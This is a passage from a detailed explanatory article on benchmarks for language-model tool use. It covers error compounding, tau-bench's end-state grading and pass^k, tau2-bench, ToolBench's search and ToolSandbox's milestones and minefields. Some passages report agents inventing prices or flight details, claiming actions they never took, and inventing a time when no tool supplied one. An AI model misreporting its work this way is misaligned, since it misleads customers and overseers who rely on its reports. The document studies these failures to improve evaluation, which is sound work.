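| Home Search | At least four | 76.6% | 98.0% |
| Trip Booking | Several | 91.5% | 99.2% |
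| Google Sheets | One in a typical task | 5.7% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 must have been more accurate per call on Home Search and Trip Booking than on Open Weather. At its Open Weather accuracy, it would complete a four-call task 44% of the time, and it did much better than that on both Home Search and Trip Booking. Both are open-loop tasks, so it couldn't have done better by repairing its errors.

Google Sheets was by far the hardest of the five, even though the typical task in the paper takes a single call. For example, the user wants to change the price of beef to 10 in a small table, and the correct call is `worksheet.update("C2", 10)`. The difficulty is working out that the price is in cell C2. With worked examples, GPT-4's score rose from 5.7% to 68.6%, so a large part of what it lacked was knowledge of how to use this software. After training on examples for all the tools, the open model LLaMA-30B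 completed 85.8% of the trip bookings but only 2.9% of the spreadsheet tasks.

WebShop, a simulated online shop, is one of the suite's multi-step tasks, where the model sees results as it goes. It offers only two functions, search and click, and GPT-4 scored zero. That may be because the task is long or because the web pages are hard to read. We can't tell which from the suite, because its tasks differ in so many respects at once.

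### When the estimate is too low

*ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports both the accuracy of individual calls and the success rate for whole tasks, so readers can compare the two on the same attempts. The benchmark has 1,000 travel requests that use 43 functions from Booking.com and take an average of 5.07 calls each. The user often gives information indirectly, and the model has to work out the arguments from the request and from earlier results.

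The table shows the figures for GPT-4o. The estimate raises the call accuracy to the power of the average number of calls.

| Type of task | Average calls | Call accuracy | Estimated success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractions | 3.60 | 87.6% | 62% | 82.0% |
| Hotels | 4.29 | 82.0% | 43% | 70.0% |
| Car rental | 4.57 | 86.9% | 53% | 72.0% |
| Flights | 5.33 | 85.5% | 43% | 65.3% |
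| Several types combined | 6.00 | 75.1% | 18% | 42.8% |
| All | 5.07 | 80.6% | 33% | 60.5% |

Success is lowest on the tasks that need the most calls, and on tau-bench it similarly falls as tasks need more write calls. But in every row it is at least 19 points above the estimate. Other models also exceed their estimates. The formula gives 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed 61.0% of the tasks, and 6% or 7% for the open model Qwen2.5-72B, which completed 40.1%.

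Part of the explanation is that errors come in groups. In 21.0% of GPT-4o's errors, it gave its final answer before making all the necessary calls, and a model that stops after two of five calls gets the other three wrong. The dataset adds to this effect because Zhong and colleagues made 100 requests and varied the details of each to get 1,000, so a model that misunderstands one of the originals is likely to fail all ten versions.

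Repair probably contributes as well. When a call is wrong, the program returns an error message and lets the model try again, so a model may make a mistake that lowers its call accuracy and still complete the task. The published averages don't separate repaired errors from grouped ones. Separating them would take repeated attempts at each task and a count of the failed calls the model later corrected.

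### Varying length and dependencies separately

Longer travel requests also tend to be more complicated, so it is hard to separate length from difficulty. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* by generating artificial tasks. Their program, FuncBenchGen, creates a graph in which each point is a function and each arrow means that one function needs another's output. The functions have meaningless names, such as `func_yep`, and the variables have random three-digit values, so a model can't have seen the answers in training.

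The model gets a description of each function and a few starting values, and must find the value of a target variable. It doesn't see the graph, so it has to work out from the descriptions which functions to call and in what order. If it calls a function with a wrong input, it gets back a random wrong number instead of an error message, so a mistake can pass unnoticed into later calls.

The researchers tested tasks that required 5, 10 and 20 calls. In the table below, the figure in brackets is the accuracy per call that would produce the measured success rate if the simple formula were correct.

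| Model | 5 calls | 10 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% (94%) | 38.2% (91%) | 15.0% (91%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% (86%) | 14.4% (82%) | 6.0% (87%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% (64%) | 8.2% (78%) | 3.8% (85%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% (65%) | 2.2% (68%) | 0.2% (73%) |

If the formula held, the figure in brackets would stay the same across each row. For GPT-5 it falls a little between 5 and 10 calls and then stays level. For Qwen3 it rises from 64% to 85%. This doesn't mean that Qwen3 made calls more accurately in longer tasks, because the averages combine easy and difficult graphs, and a model that solves a few easy graphs at every length will seem to improve.

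The shape of the graph mattered as much as its size. On tasks that needed ten calls, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% when nine functions fed directly into the last one, but fewer than 30% when the longest chain of dependent functions had a depth between 4 and 8. These rates imply an accuracy per call of 99% in the first case and below 89% in the second. Irrelevant functions also made the tasks harder, especially when they accepted the same types of value as the necessary ones.

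Maekawa and colleagues then sorted the errors by type. In 79.6% of GPT-5's errors, the model tried to use a value it had not yet obtained, and in 20.4% it used a wrong value. Almost none of its calls named a function that didn't exist or had the wrong number of inputs. APIBench was designed in 2023 mainly to catch invented functions, and a test for those would have missed nearly all of these errors.

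A small change to the program supports the view that the model was losing track of values. After each call, the program repeated all the values the model had found so far, including wrong ones. GPT-5's success on five-call tasks with related but irrelevant functions rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, although the model received no new information. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or nothing from the same change.

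### Whether accuracy falls as a task goes on

The FuncBenchGen results are averages over whole tasks, so they don't show when a model starts to make mistakes. Sinha and colleagues looked at this by making each step as easy as possible. They gave the model a dictionary that maps common words to numbers. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no outside knowledge or planning.

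Nearly all the models tested this way got the first step right almost every time, but whole-task accuracy for even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken about 69 turns to reach that point. The simple formula assumes that accuracy per turn stays constant, but it fell as the task went on.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell because the conversation grew longer or because the model had made earlier mistakes. To separate the two, they replaced the model's past answers with their own and varied the share that were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct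 history almost perfectly, but earlier errors still made them less accurate.

These models answered immediately. When the researchers let Qwen3 models reason before answering, a mode often called thinking, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same however many earlier answers were wrong. The researchers suggest this is partly because the models worked out each turn afresh and didn't refer back to their previous answers. Removing old turns from the conversation also helped models that didn't think, but this works only when a task doesn't depend on what happened much earlier.

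In a further experiment, the models added up lists of numbers in a single turn, and the researchers looked for the longest list on which each model was right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies an accuracy of about 99.99% per step, compared with 91% per call for the same model on the longer FuncBenchGen tasks. A model's p therefore depends on the kind of task, so a value measured on one kind cannot be used for another.

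It is less clear whether accuracy falls during realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed attempts on three other benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They note that whether a step in such a task was correct is often a matter of opinion.

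Other research measures a task's length by the time a person needs for it instead of the number of steps. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has tested models on software tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fitted METR's results about as well as the curve METR had used. This is the simple formula with minutes in place of calls. Under it, a model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks, 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 52 seconds.

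A constant failure rate fit the data only approximately. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time, whereas a constant failure rate predicts a factor of about three. Ord had already pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could cause such a discrepancy, but in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) he gave up the constant rate and concluded that models become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

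Zhao disagrees with this conclusion because combining easy and hard tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a declining one. METR had run many of its tasks several times, so Zhao could also check how often two attempts at the same task both succeeded. None of the models showed clear evidence of a declining failure rate. For the five strongest models in an older set of METR's results, including o3 and GPT-5, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. Most of the strongest models in a newer set showed the same pattern, but it disappeared when Zhao analysed tasks with measured human times separately from those with estimated times.

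Even the older results have two possible explanations. Models may become more likely to fail as they work, perhaps because their errors compound. Or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for a model from the start. Zhao concludes that we can't tell from METR's data which explanation is right, because nobody has run the same task at different lengths.

An estimate needs accuracy figures from the kind of task in question. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) recommends that developers measure reliability per step on their own tasks and plan for less than the formula predicts, because the study found that failures became more frequent as a task went on. Averages can also be misleading. The paper's projections start from a mean reliability of 61% per step and arrive at 42% success after eight steps, but putting that mean into the simple formula gives 0.61^8, or 2%,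 which is about twenty times too low.

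## Checking whether calls change the environment

Any estimate based on per-call accuracy assumes that each call can be marked right or wrong. For a call that writes data, the mark depends on the state of the environment when the call runs, because the same text can finish a task in one state and damage the user's records in another. tau-bench, released in June 2024, handles this by grading the database at the end of the conversation, not the text of the calls.

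### One call in two calendars

The call that moved the dinner with Ana was:

`update_event(event_id=418, start="2026-06-12T19:30")`

Suppose a second user makes the same request, but in this user's calendar the dinner is event 502 and event 418 is a dentist's appointment. The call still runs without an error, but it moves the dentist's appointment to Friday evening and leaves the dinner on Wednesday. Similarly, if the first user had made the request on 16 June, "Friday" would have meant 19 June, and the same call would have moved the dinner to a date in the past.

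A tool works like a function T that takes the current state s and a call a, and returns a new state s′ and an output o:

T(s, a) = (s′, o)

A text match checks only the call. When two users' calendars start out different, the same call can produce the correct calendar for one user and the wrong one for the other. Text matching must still give both calls the same score.

Different calls can also lead to the same state. A model that moves the dinner to Thursday by mistake, notices, and then moves it to Friday leaves the calendar correct, but a text match against the reference calls would still count an error.

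Single-call tests avoid the problem because the designer settles the state in advance, as in the rewritten dinner item, but nobody does this for the model in real use. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a valid call can leave the work undone. An agent may name the wrong record, update a record before getting a required confirmation, or write an acceptable reply without changing the database.

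API-Bank and ToolTalk were already checking the effects of calls before 2024, but both replayed conversations, so a model mostly acted in a state that the designers had prepared. In tau-bench and in ToolSandbox, whose settings depend on one another, the model has to work in whatever state its own earlier calls have produced.

### How tau-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service for an online shop and an airline. The model under test plays the service agent, and a second language model plays the customer.

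| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Tools that write to the database | 7 | 6 |
| Other tools | 8 | 7 |
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |

Neither the agent nor the customer can see the database directly. The agent has to call a tool to read or change it. Each tool is a deterministic Python function, so the same call in the same state always produces the same new state and output. If two attempts at a task turn out differently, the difference comes from something written by the agent or the customer, both of which are language models.

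The agent also receives a written policy. In retail, for example, it can exchange an item only for another version of the same product. The airline rules are more complex, and some depend on timing. In one example, a customer wants to change a basic economy reservation. The policy forbids this but allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the customer, who booked 21 hours ago, decides to cancel. The agent's call to `cancel_reservation` is correct, but the same call four hours later would break the policy.

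The tools enforce only some of these rules. If the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the number of free bags depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin class, and the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for and enter the number itself. If the number is wrong, it goes into the database without any warning. Software in real companies often leaves such decisions to the employee too.

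GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that gives the customer's identity, wishes and preferences. The agent can't see this instruction. The customer sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and ends the conversation when there is nothing more to ask. Because GPT-4 samples its replies at random, the customer may phrase the same request differently in every attempt. The agent is limited to 30 tool calls and messages in total.

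Yao and colleagues designed the databases, tools and policies by hand, had GPT-4 write code to generate most of the records, and then wrote the tasks. The hardest part was making sure that each task had exactly one correct final database. If an instruction doesn't say which card the customer wants to use, the simulated customer may choose a different one each time, and a correct attempt could fail. The researchers ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks on which it rarely or never succeeded. They acknowledge that refining the tasks with one model may have introduced bias.

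### One customer, several conversations

In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. Under the task's instruction, she then prefers whichever option saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save.

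The reference answer contains one write call, to the tool `return_delivered_order_items`. Its three arguments identify Mei's order, the bottle and the credit card that should receive the refund. The reference answer also contains two amounts that the agent has to tell her, the price of the bottle (54.04) and what is evidently the saving from the exchange (41.64).

The reward for an attempt is the product of two numbers, each 0 or 1:

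r = r_action × r_output

The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the reference database, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Under these rules, Mei's conversation could end in the following ways.

| What the agent does | Database matches? | Both amounts given? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both amounts, lets Mei choose, and returns the bottle | Yes | Yes | 1 |
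| Looks up several unrelated products first, then does the same | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Tries a payment method that isn't in her profile, gets an error, and repeats the call with the right card | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Gives both amounts but exchanges the bed and the chair | No | Yes | 0 |
| Returns the bottle but refunds a different valid payment method | No | Yes | 0 |
| Returns the bottle but mentions only the $54.04 | Yes | No | 0 |
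| Gives both amounts and says it has returned the bottle, but never makes the call | No | Yes | 0 |
| Gives both amounts and returns the bottle without asking Mei to confirm | Yes | Yes | 1, although the policy requires confirmation |

The first three conversations differ in length, wording and calls, but all pass. One wrong write call is enough to fail a conversation, even if everything else in it was correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the weakness shown in the last row, which is that a reward of 1 may be necessary for a good attempt but isn't sufficient.

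The check on the agent's messages is crude. It looks for the characters "54.04" anywhere in the text, so an agent that rounds the amount to $54 fails, while one that wrongly says $154.04 would pass this part of the check. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement in *MUA-RL* when they trained models on these tasks, because they found that it interfered with learning to call the tools correctly. A given success rate would be easier to achieve with their reward than with the original.

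Comparing whole databases works well for Mei's return because the return tool takes only identifiers. It would be harder for the dinner with Ana, because "Dinner is now on Friday at 7:30" and "We've moved dinner to 7:30 on Friday" mean the same thing but leave different messages in the database. The designer would have to leave the wording out of the comparison or judge it another way.

In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal (2026) object that fully deterministic environments for this kind of scoring, such as tau-bench's, take a lot of work to build and revise. They propose having a language model simulate the environment while still grading the final state. That would save work, but the same call in the same state would no longer be guaranteed to have the same effect.

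Other designers have accepted this trade-off. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) tests agents that generate on-screen forms for the user, and it counts an attempt as successful only if the database exactly matches the reference. In *𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra's successor to tau-bench, the agent works for a simulated bank and has to search 698 documents for the relevant rules. Success still depends on the database, which shows, for example, whether the agent has opened a dispute or frozen a card.

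### The first results

The scores Yao and colleagues published are now of historical interest, but they show how much harder these tasks were than single calls for 2024 models.

| Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.2% | 34.7% |
| Mistral Large | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 10.8% |

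With only 50 airline tasks, a score near 35% could be off by up to 13 percentage points in either direction, so the top three models are effectively tied there. The retail gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus is more informative.

Retail tasks that needed more write calls were harder for both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5. Errors may have compounded, but a customer with four requests also gives the agent more to keep track of.

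To find out why attempts failed, Yao and colleagues read one GPT-4o conversation for each of the 115 retail tasks. Forty had failed. Four of those failed because the customer's instruction contained a typo or an ambiguity, and the agent was responsible for the other 36.

In 20 of these (about 55%), the agent used a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. One customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one and preferred a mains adapter to battery or USB power. GPT-4o identified the right tool but failed to find the one lamp in the inventory that fitted. A single-call test that supplied the lamp's number would have removed the need to search for it. Wrong information can also damage the database indirectly. If the agent misquotes a price, the customer may cancel or exchange something because of it, and the agent's next call will then carry out that mistaken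 request.

Nine failures (25%) were wrong decisions, where the agent misunderstood the policy and made the wrong kind of call, such as exchanging one item when the policy required it to collect all of them first. In the remaining seven (19%), the agent completed only part of the request. One customer wanted to correct the address on all of their orders, and the agent stopped after checking the first. Every call in such a conversation may be correct, and a scorer that marks each call separately can't detect the calls that the agent never made.

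Yao and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on the policy by removing it from their instructions. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks, but from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks. (The 33.2% is slightly lower than the airline score in the main results.) GPT-3.5 lost 5.5 percentage points on retail tasks and 1.2 on airline tasks.

The shop's rules are close to common sense, so GPT-4o could usually guess them. Few people would guess an airline's baggage rules, and GPT-4o evidently used the policy document for those. GPT-3.5 did almost as badly with the airline policy as without it, which suggests it couldn't apply the rules even when it had them. A good retail score is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow a company's unusual rules.

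### Running the same task again

A company that uses a model for customer service needs it to succeed every time a customer makes the same request. Yao and colleagues proposed measuring this with pass^k, the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Programming benchmarks had long used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k makes sense when a programmer can test ten candidate programs and keep one that works, but it makes less sense for refunds, because a company can't issue the same refund ten times and keep only the best attempt.

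To estimate pass^k for a task, researchers run it n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The corresponding formula for pass@k subtracts the share of groups that contain only failures:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

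Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 8 trials. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of the trials, and C(6, 4) = 15 of these groups contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. The estimate of pass@4 from the same trials is 1, because there were only two failures and every group of four therefore contains at least one success.

Raising the success rate to the fourth power would give (6/8)^4, or 0.32, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average. In a small number of trials, a model's success rate can be above or below its true rate by chance, and an overestimate raises the fourth power more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Counting groups of trials avoids this bias.

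Two models with the same average can also differ greatly in pass^k. In the table, model A succeeds in all 8 trials on half the tasks and in 4 of 8 on the rest, while model B succeeds in 6 of 8 on every task.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 75% | 75% |
| pass^4 | 51% | 21% |
| pass@4 | 99% | 100% |

Model A would be more useful to a company that could find out which half of the tasks the model handles well and send the rest to a person, because the company couldn't safely leave any of the tasks to Model B.

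GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of single attempts at retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If its chance of success had been 61.2% on every task, pass^8 would have been only about 2%. The result also shows that the tasks varied in difficulty and that GPT-4o handled some of them fairly consistently.

This fall has a different cause from the compounding of errors over a long task, although the arithmetic is similar. Compounding happens within one attempt, where a wrong call may spoil the next one. For pass^8, the program resets the database and begins a new conversation for each attempt, so a mistake in the third can't affect the fourth. A task with a single write call could therefore have a lower pass^8 than a task with ten. Pass^k measures how often the outcome changes when the task stays the same. The researchers set GPT-4o to choose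 its most likely words and let the simulated customer vary, so much of the variation presumably began with the customer's phrasing.

Recent models still show a large gap between one success and repeated success. Li, Ko and colleagues ran each of their 507 business tasks 20 times.

| Model | One attempt | All 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% |
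| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% |

Kimi-K3 was 9 points behind Claude Opus 5 on a single attempt and 30 points behind over twenty attempts. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once but few of them reliably.

The similar names make these figures easy to misread. *When Interfaces Speak*, for example, reports pass@3, which credits a model with a task if any of three sessions succeeds. The paper on tau2-bench, tau-bench's successor, loosely describes pass^k as the fraction of k runs that succeed, which would be an ordinary average.

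### Successes that broke the rules

End-state scoring reveals little about how the agent reached the final database. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models four times on every tau-bench task and had GPT-5 review the conversations. GPT-5 checked whether the agent's actions and statements agreed with the policy, whether it had done what it claimed, and whether it reported data accurately. It also checked whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Cao and colleagues then discounted every success that failed any of these checks.

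| Model, retail tasks | Success | Success without violations | pass^4 | pass^4 without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |

Across the two domains, between 27% and 78% of each model's successes involved a violation. Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking in the original retail results but lower after the review. Its faults included inventing prices and flight details, which a database comparison can't detect if the agent still makes the right write calls.

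These figures depend on GPT-5's judgments. Cao and colleagues read all 131 of the airline successes that GPT-5 had rejected and agreed with at least 93% of its verdicts for each model. That check can't reveal violations that GPT-5 missed, and GPT-5 was also judging its own conversations. The method treats all violations alike, so misstating a minor rule cancels a success just as an unauthorized refund does. The share of successes that would have harmed a customer is therefore probably smaller than the share rejected. Still, a company with strict procedures would need to review some conversations as well as the final database.

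### When the user can change the state too

In tau-bench, only the agent can change the database. That is realistic for a refund but not for technical support, where the customer has to operate the device. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which both sides have tools. The agent can look up a customer's account and, for example, enable roaming on a line. The customer has a simulated phone with 30 tools, half of which change something. If the phone is in airplane mode, the agent can't turn that mode off itself, so it has to ask the customer to check and then explain what to do.

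The phone's `toggle_airplane_mode()` tool shows why the state matters. The call has no arguments, so its text is always the same, but it restores the connection if airplane mode is on and cuts it off if airplane mode is off. The customer makes this call, not the agent, so a scorer that compared the agent's calls with a reference would miss the step that solved the problem.

A program builds the telecom tasks from small parts. Each part has functions to create a fault, fix it, and test whether the fix worked. For example, a task might begin by switching on airplane mode and end with a check that the phone has service. By combining faults, the program produced 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers selected 114. The program also confirmed that each task remained unsolved until every fix was in place.

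Scoring in this domain relies on those final tests and doesn't compare the whole database. Any state that meets the stated conditions passes, so the designers don't have to ensure that only one outcome is correct. But a harmful change can go unnoticed if no condition covers it. AppWorld checks for such changes explicitly.

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34% of the telecom tasks, compared with 74% in retail and 56% in airline. To find out how much of the difficulty came from working with a customer, Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without one and gave the agent all the tools. GPT-4.1 still solved only about half of the tasks, 18 percentage points more than when it had to guide a customer. The difference for o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, was 25 points. Both models' scores dropped as tasks needed more actions, and with a customer involved they were close to zero on tasks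 that needed more than seven.

The retail and airline scores from tau2-bench aren't directly comparable with those from the original tau-bench. Zhao and colleagues note that tau2-bench changed some of the tools, revised the policies and made the evaluation stricter.

Simulated customers also make mistakes, and two studies differ on how often these matter. Yao and colleagues examined 50 failed airline attempts and attributed one to the customer. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer, and the customer made an error serious enough to prevent success in 13 of 100 airline conversations. GPT-4.1 fails about 44% of the airline tasks, so customer errors could account for up to 30% of its failures. The two teams used different models as the customer and may have used different standards for attributing a failure to it.

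In telecom, the rate of such errors was only 6%. Barres and colleagues attribute this to the simulated phone. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer can check the phone and report what it shows, so the language model playing the customer has less to make up.

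## Testing recovery from failed calls

In tau-bench, an agent that tries an invalid payment method, reads the error and retries with the right card gets the same reward as an agent that chose the right card first. That is fair, because the customer gets the same refund, but the reward doesn't measure how often a model's calls fail or what the model does next. To measure recovery, a benchmark has to make calls fail reproducibly and record how the model responds.

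### What recovery involves

In the dinner example, the model tried to move the event without giving a time, and the calendar returned an error. The model then took several steps to get from that error to messaging Ana, and a model can go wrong at any of them.

| Step | In the dinner example | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | The model sees that the update failed | It tells the user the dinner has moved |
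| Read the error | It learns that `start` needs a time | It sends the same call again |
| Find the cause | It had entered only a date | It decides the event number is wrong and searches the calendar again |
| Choose a repair | It adds 19:30, the original time | It makes up a different time |
| Resume the task | It goes on to message Ana | It stops once the calendar is correct |

The calendar's error message names the faulty argument, so the cause is easy to find. Other failures produce no error message. In one attempt that Lu and colleagues describe, GPT-4o searched for a shop, got several matching locations and set a reminder at the first one without asking the user which was right. Every call worked, so nothing prompted the model to reconsider.

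A test that ends at the first call can't cover any of these steps, because the model never receives the error. Single-call items therefore can't measure the repair rate r from the compounding formula, however many are added.

ToolTalk and ToolBench, both from 2023, returned the results of failed calls and let models try again. But their main scores cover the whole attempt at a task, so they don't show how many errors a model repaired. Qin and colleagues recognized that models were getting stuck on errors and proposed an algorithm to help them recover.

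### ToolBench's search for another route

Most agents at the time used a method called ReAct, in which the model writes down a thought, makes a call, reads the result and repeats the cycle. Qin and colleagues found two problems with it. One mistaken call could lead to more, as when a model kept calling an API in the same wrong way. The model also tried only one approach, so even GPT-4 often failed to find a solution.

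Their alternative treats the task as a tree. Each point in the tree is a conversation up to some moment, and each branch is a different next call. The search works as follows:

1. The model makes a call, reads the result and continues along the same branch for as long as it looks promising.
2. If the model reaches a final answer, the search ends.
3. If the model decides that the branch is hopeless, it calls a special function to give up.
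4. The program returns to an earlier point in the conversation, shows the model what it has already tried there and asks for something different.

This is a depth-first search, which follows one branch to the end before starting another. A breadth-first search would develop many branches side by side, which takes more computation when one working solution is enough. A textbook depth-first search would generate several possible calls at each point and have a language model rank them. Qin and colleagues skipped the ranking because the first call the model generated was usually the best. If the model never abandons a branch, the search is identical to ReAct and takes no more computation.

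In a preliminary experiment, ChatGPT passed 35.3% of the tasks with ReAct and 63.8% with the search. Some of that gain could have come from making more calls, so the researchers also restarted ReAct from the beginning until it had cost as much as the search. That raised its pass rate to only 44.5%. Going back to a point partway through the task evidently worked better than starting again.

| Model | Pass rate with ReAct | Pass rate with search |
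|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 57.2% | 71.1% |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0% | 66.7% |
| ChatGPT | 40.2% | 64.8% |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 16.5% | 43.1% |
| Claude 2 | 6.8% | 22.6% |

ToolLLaMA nearly ties ChatGPT on ToolBench only when a search lets the models go back and try other calls. With ReAct, it is 11 points behind. Most applications don't rewind a conversation when a model gets stuck, so the ReAct scores are more relevant to their developers.

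The scoring rules may also have favoured the search, because ToolEval can pass a model that gives up after trying all the APIs, and a search tries more of them than a single run does. The published figures don't separate these passes from completed tasks.

### What an abandoned branch leaves behind

The search assumes that an abandoned branch has no lasting effect, which Qin and colleagues don't discuss. When the program rewinds the conversation, it doesn't undo any changes that the model's calls have made to the services.

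This doesn't matter for read calls. A model that searches the calendar for "dinner Ana", finds nothing and then searches by date leaves the calendar as it was. Nearly all of ToolBench's services are of this kind, if Lu and colleagues are right to class them as stateless.

Abandoning a branch does not undo its write calls. Suppose the model creates a new dinner on Friday when it should have moved the existing one, then gets stuck and abandons that branch. On the next branch, it moves the original event correctly. The conversation now shows a clean solution, but the calendar has two dinners on Friday. The model may not know about the duplicate, because the program lists only the alternatives tried where the branches divide, and the model may have created the unwanted event later. If the abandoned branch included a message to the wrong Ana, no later call could take it back.

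ToolBench's prompt tells the model that state changes are irreversible and that it can't return to an earlier state, but the search program then returns the model to an earlier point in the conversation. The prompt describes applications that send messages or book flights more accurately than the search program does.

A test environment can avoid the problem by restoring its databases along with the conversation. ToolSandbox stores a snapshot of its databases at every turn, although it uses the snapshots for scoring. But in real use, an agent usually has to continue from whatever state its mistake produced.

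### Failed calls as noise

Recovery was also hard to study in ToolBench because many failures were not caused by the model. RapidAPI's services could be out of order, slow or badly maintained. Qin and colleagues had discarded the services that failed their tests. This was sensible for a benchmark of ordinary tool use, but it meant treating failure as a defect in the data.

The filtering couldn't prevent a service from failing later, and a model tested during an outage would get errors it often had no way to fix.

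StableToolBench, released by Guo and colleagues in 2024, stores earlier responses from web services and returns them when a model makes the same call again. If it has no stored response, a language model simulates the service. This lets two laboratories test their models under much the same conditions. Lu and colleagues suggest a similar store of responses for the few ToolSandbox tools that still depend on web services.

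Simulating the tools in StableToolBench made comparisons fairer, but it also removed the outages. Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* that such simulation preserves the assumption that every tool is available. A test of recovery needs failures that the model has some way to repair and that are as repeatable as StableToolBench's responses.

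### ToolSandbox's repairable failures

ToolSandbox, which Lu and colleagues at Apple released in August 2024, builds such failures into a simulated phone. It has 34 tools in 11 areas, including contacts, messages, reminders and weather. Many of the tools work only if the phone has the right settings.

| Setting | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Cellular service on | Sending a message |
| Wi-Fi on | Looking up information from web services, such as share prices |
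| Location service on | Finding the phone's current location |
| Low battery mode off | Turning on any of the other three |

About 44% of the tools depend on one of these settings, change it or report it. The user's request doesn't mention the settings. In the text-message task described earlier, the model gets no sign that cellular service is off until `send_message` returns a connection error. It then has to turn the service on before trying again.

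When the phone is in low battery mode, the model's attempt to turn on cellular service also fails, this time with a permission error. The model has to turn off low battery mode, turn on cellular service and then resend the message. Models often lost track of the unfinished steps. In one attempt, GPT-4 needed the phone's location and found that low battery mode had to be turned off first. It turned the mode off but then requested the location again without turning on location service, so the call failed again.

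The user never asked to change any of these settings, and a careful assistant might check with the user before turning off low battery mode, but ToolSandbox doesn't require this.

### Milestones and minefields

Several sequences of calls can complete the same task, so ToolSandbox doesn't compare an attempt with a single reference sequence. Its designers specify milestones, which are events that must happen, and minefields, which are events that must not. The text-message task has four milestones:

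1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The model searches for the contact with the right arguments.
3. The model calls `send_message` with the right arguments.
4. The message database contains a message with the right number and roughly the right text.

Milestones 1 and 2 can happen in either order, but both must come before 3, and 3 must come before 4. For each milestone, the scorer calculates a similarity between 0 and 1 at every turn. A setting or a phone number has to match exactly, while the text of a message gets partial credit for wording it shares with the reference. The scorer then matches milestones to turns in whichever permitted order gives the highest average. With m milestones, the score before any penalty is

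milestone score = (sim₁ + sim₂ + … + simₘ) / m

The final score is 0 if the attempt matches a minefield to any degree, and otherwise equals the milestone score. Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for impossible tasks. In one of these, the model needs the current time but has no tool that provides it, so any call to `timestamp_diff` must contain an invented time. GPT-4 made the call and scored 0.

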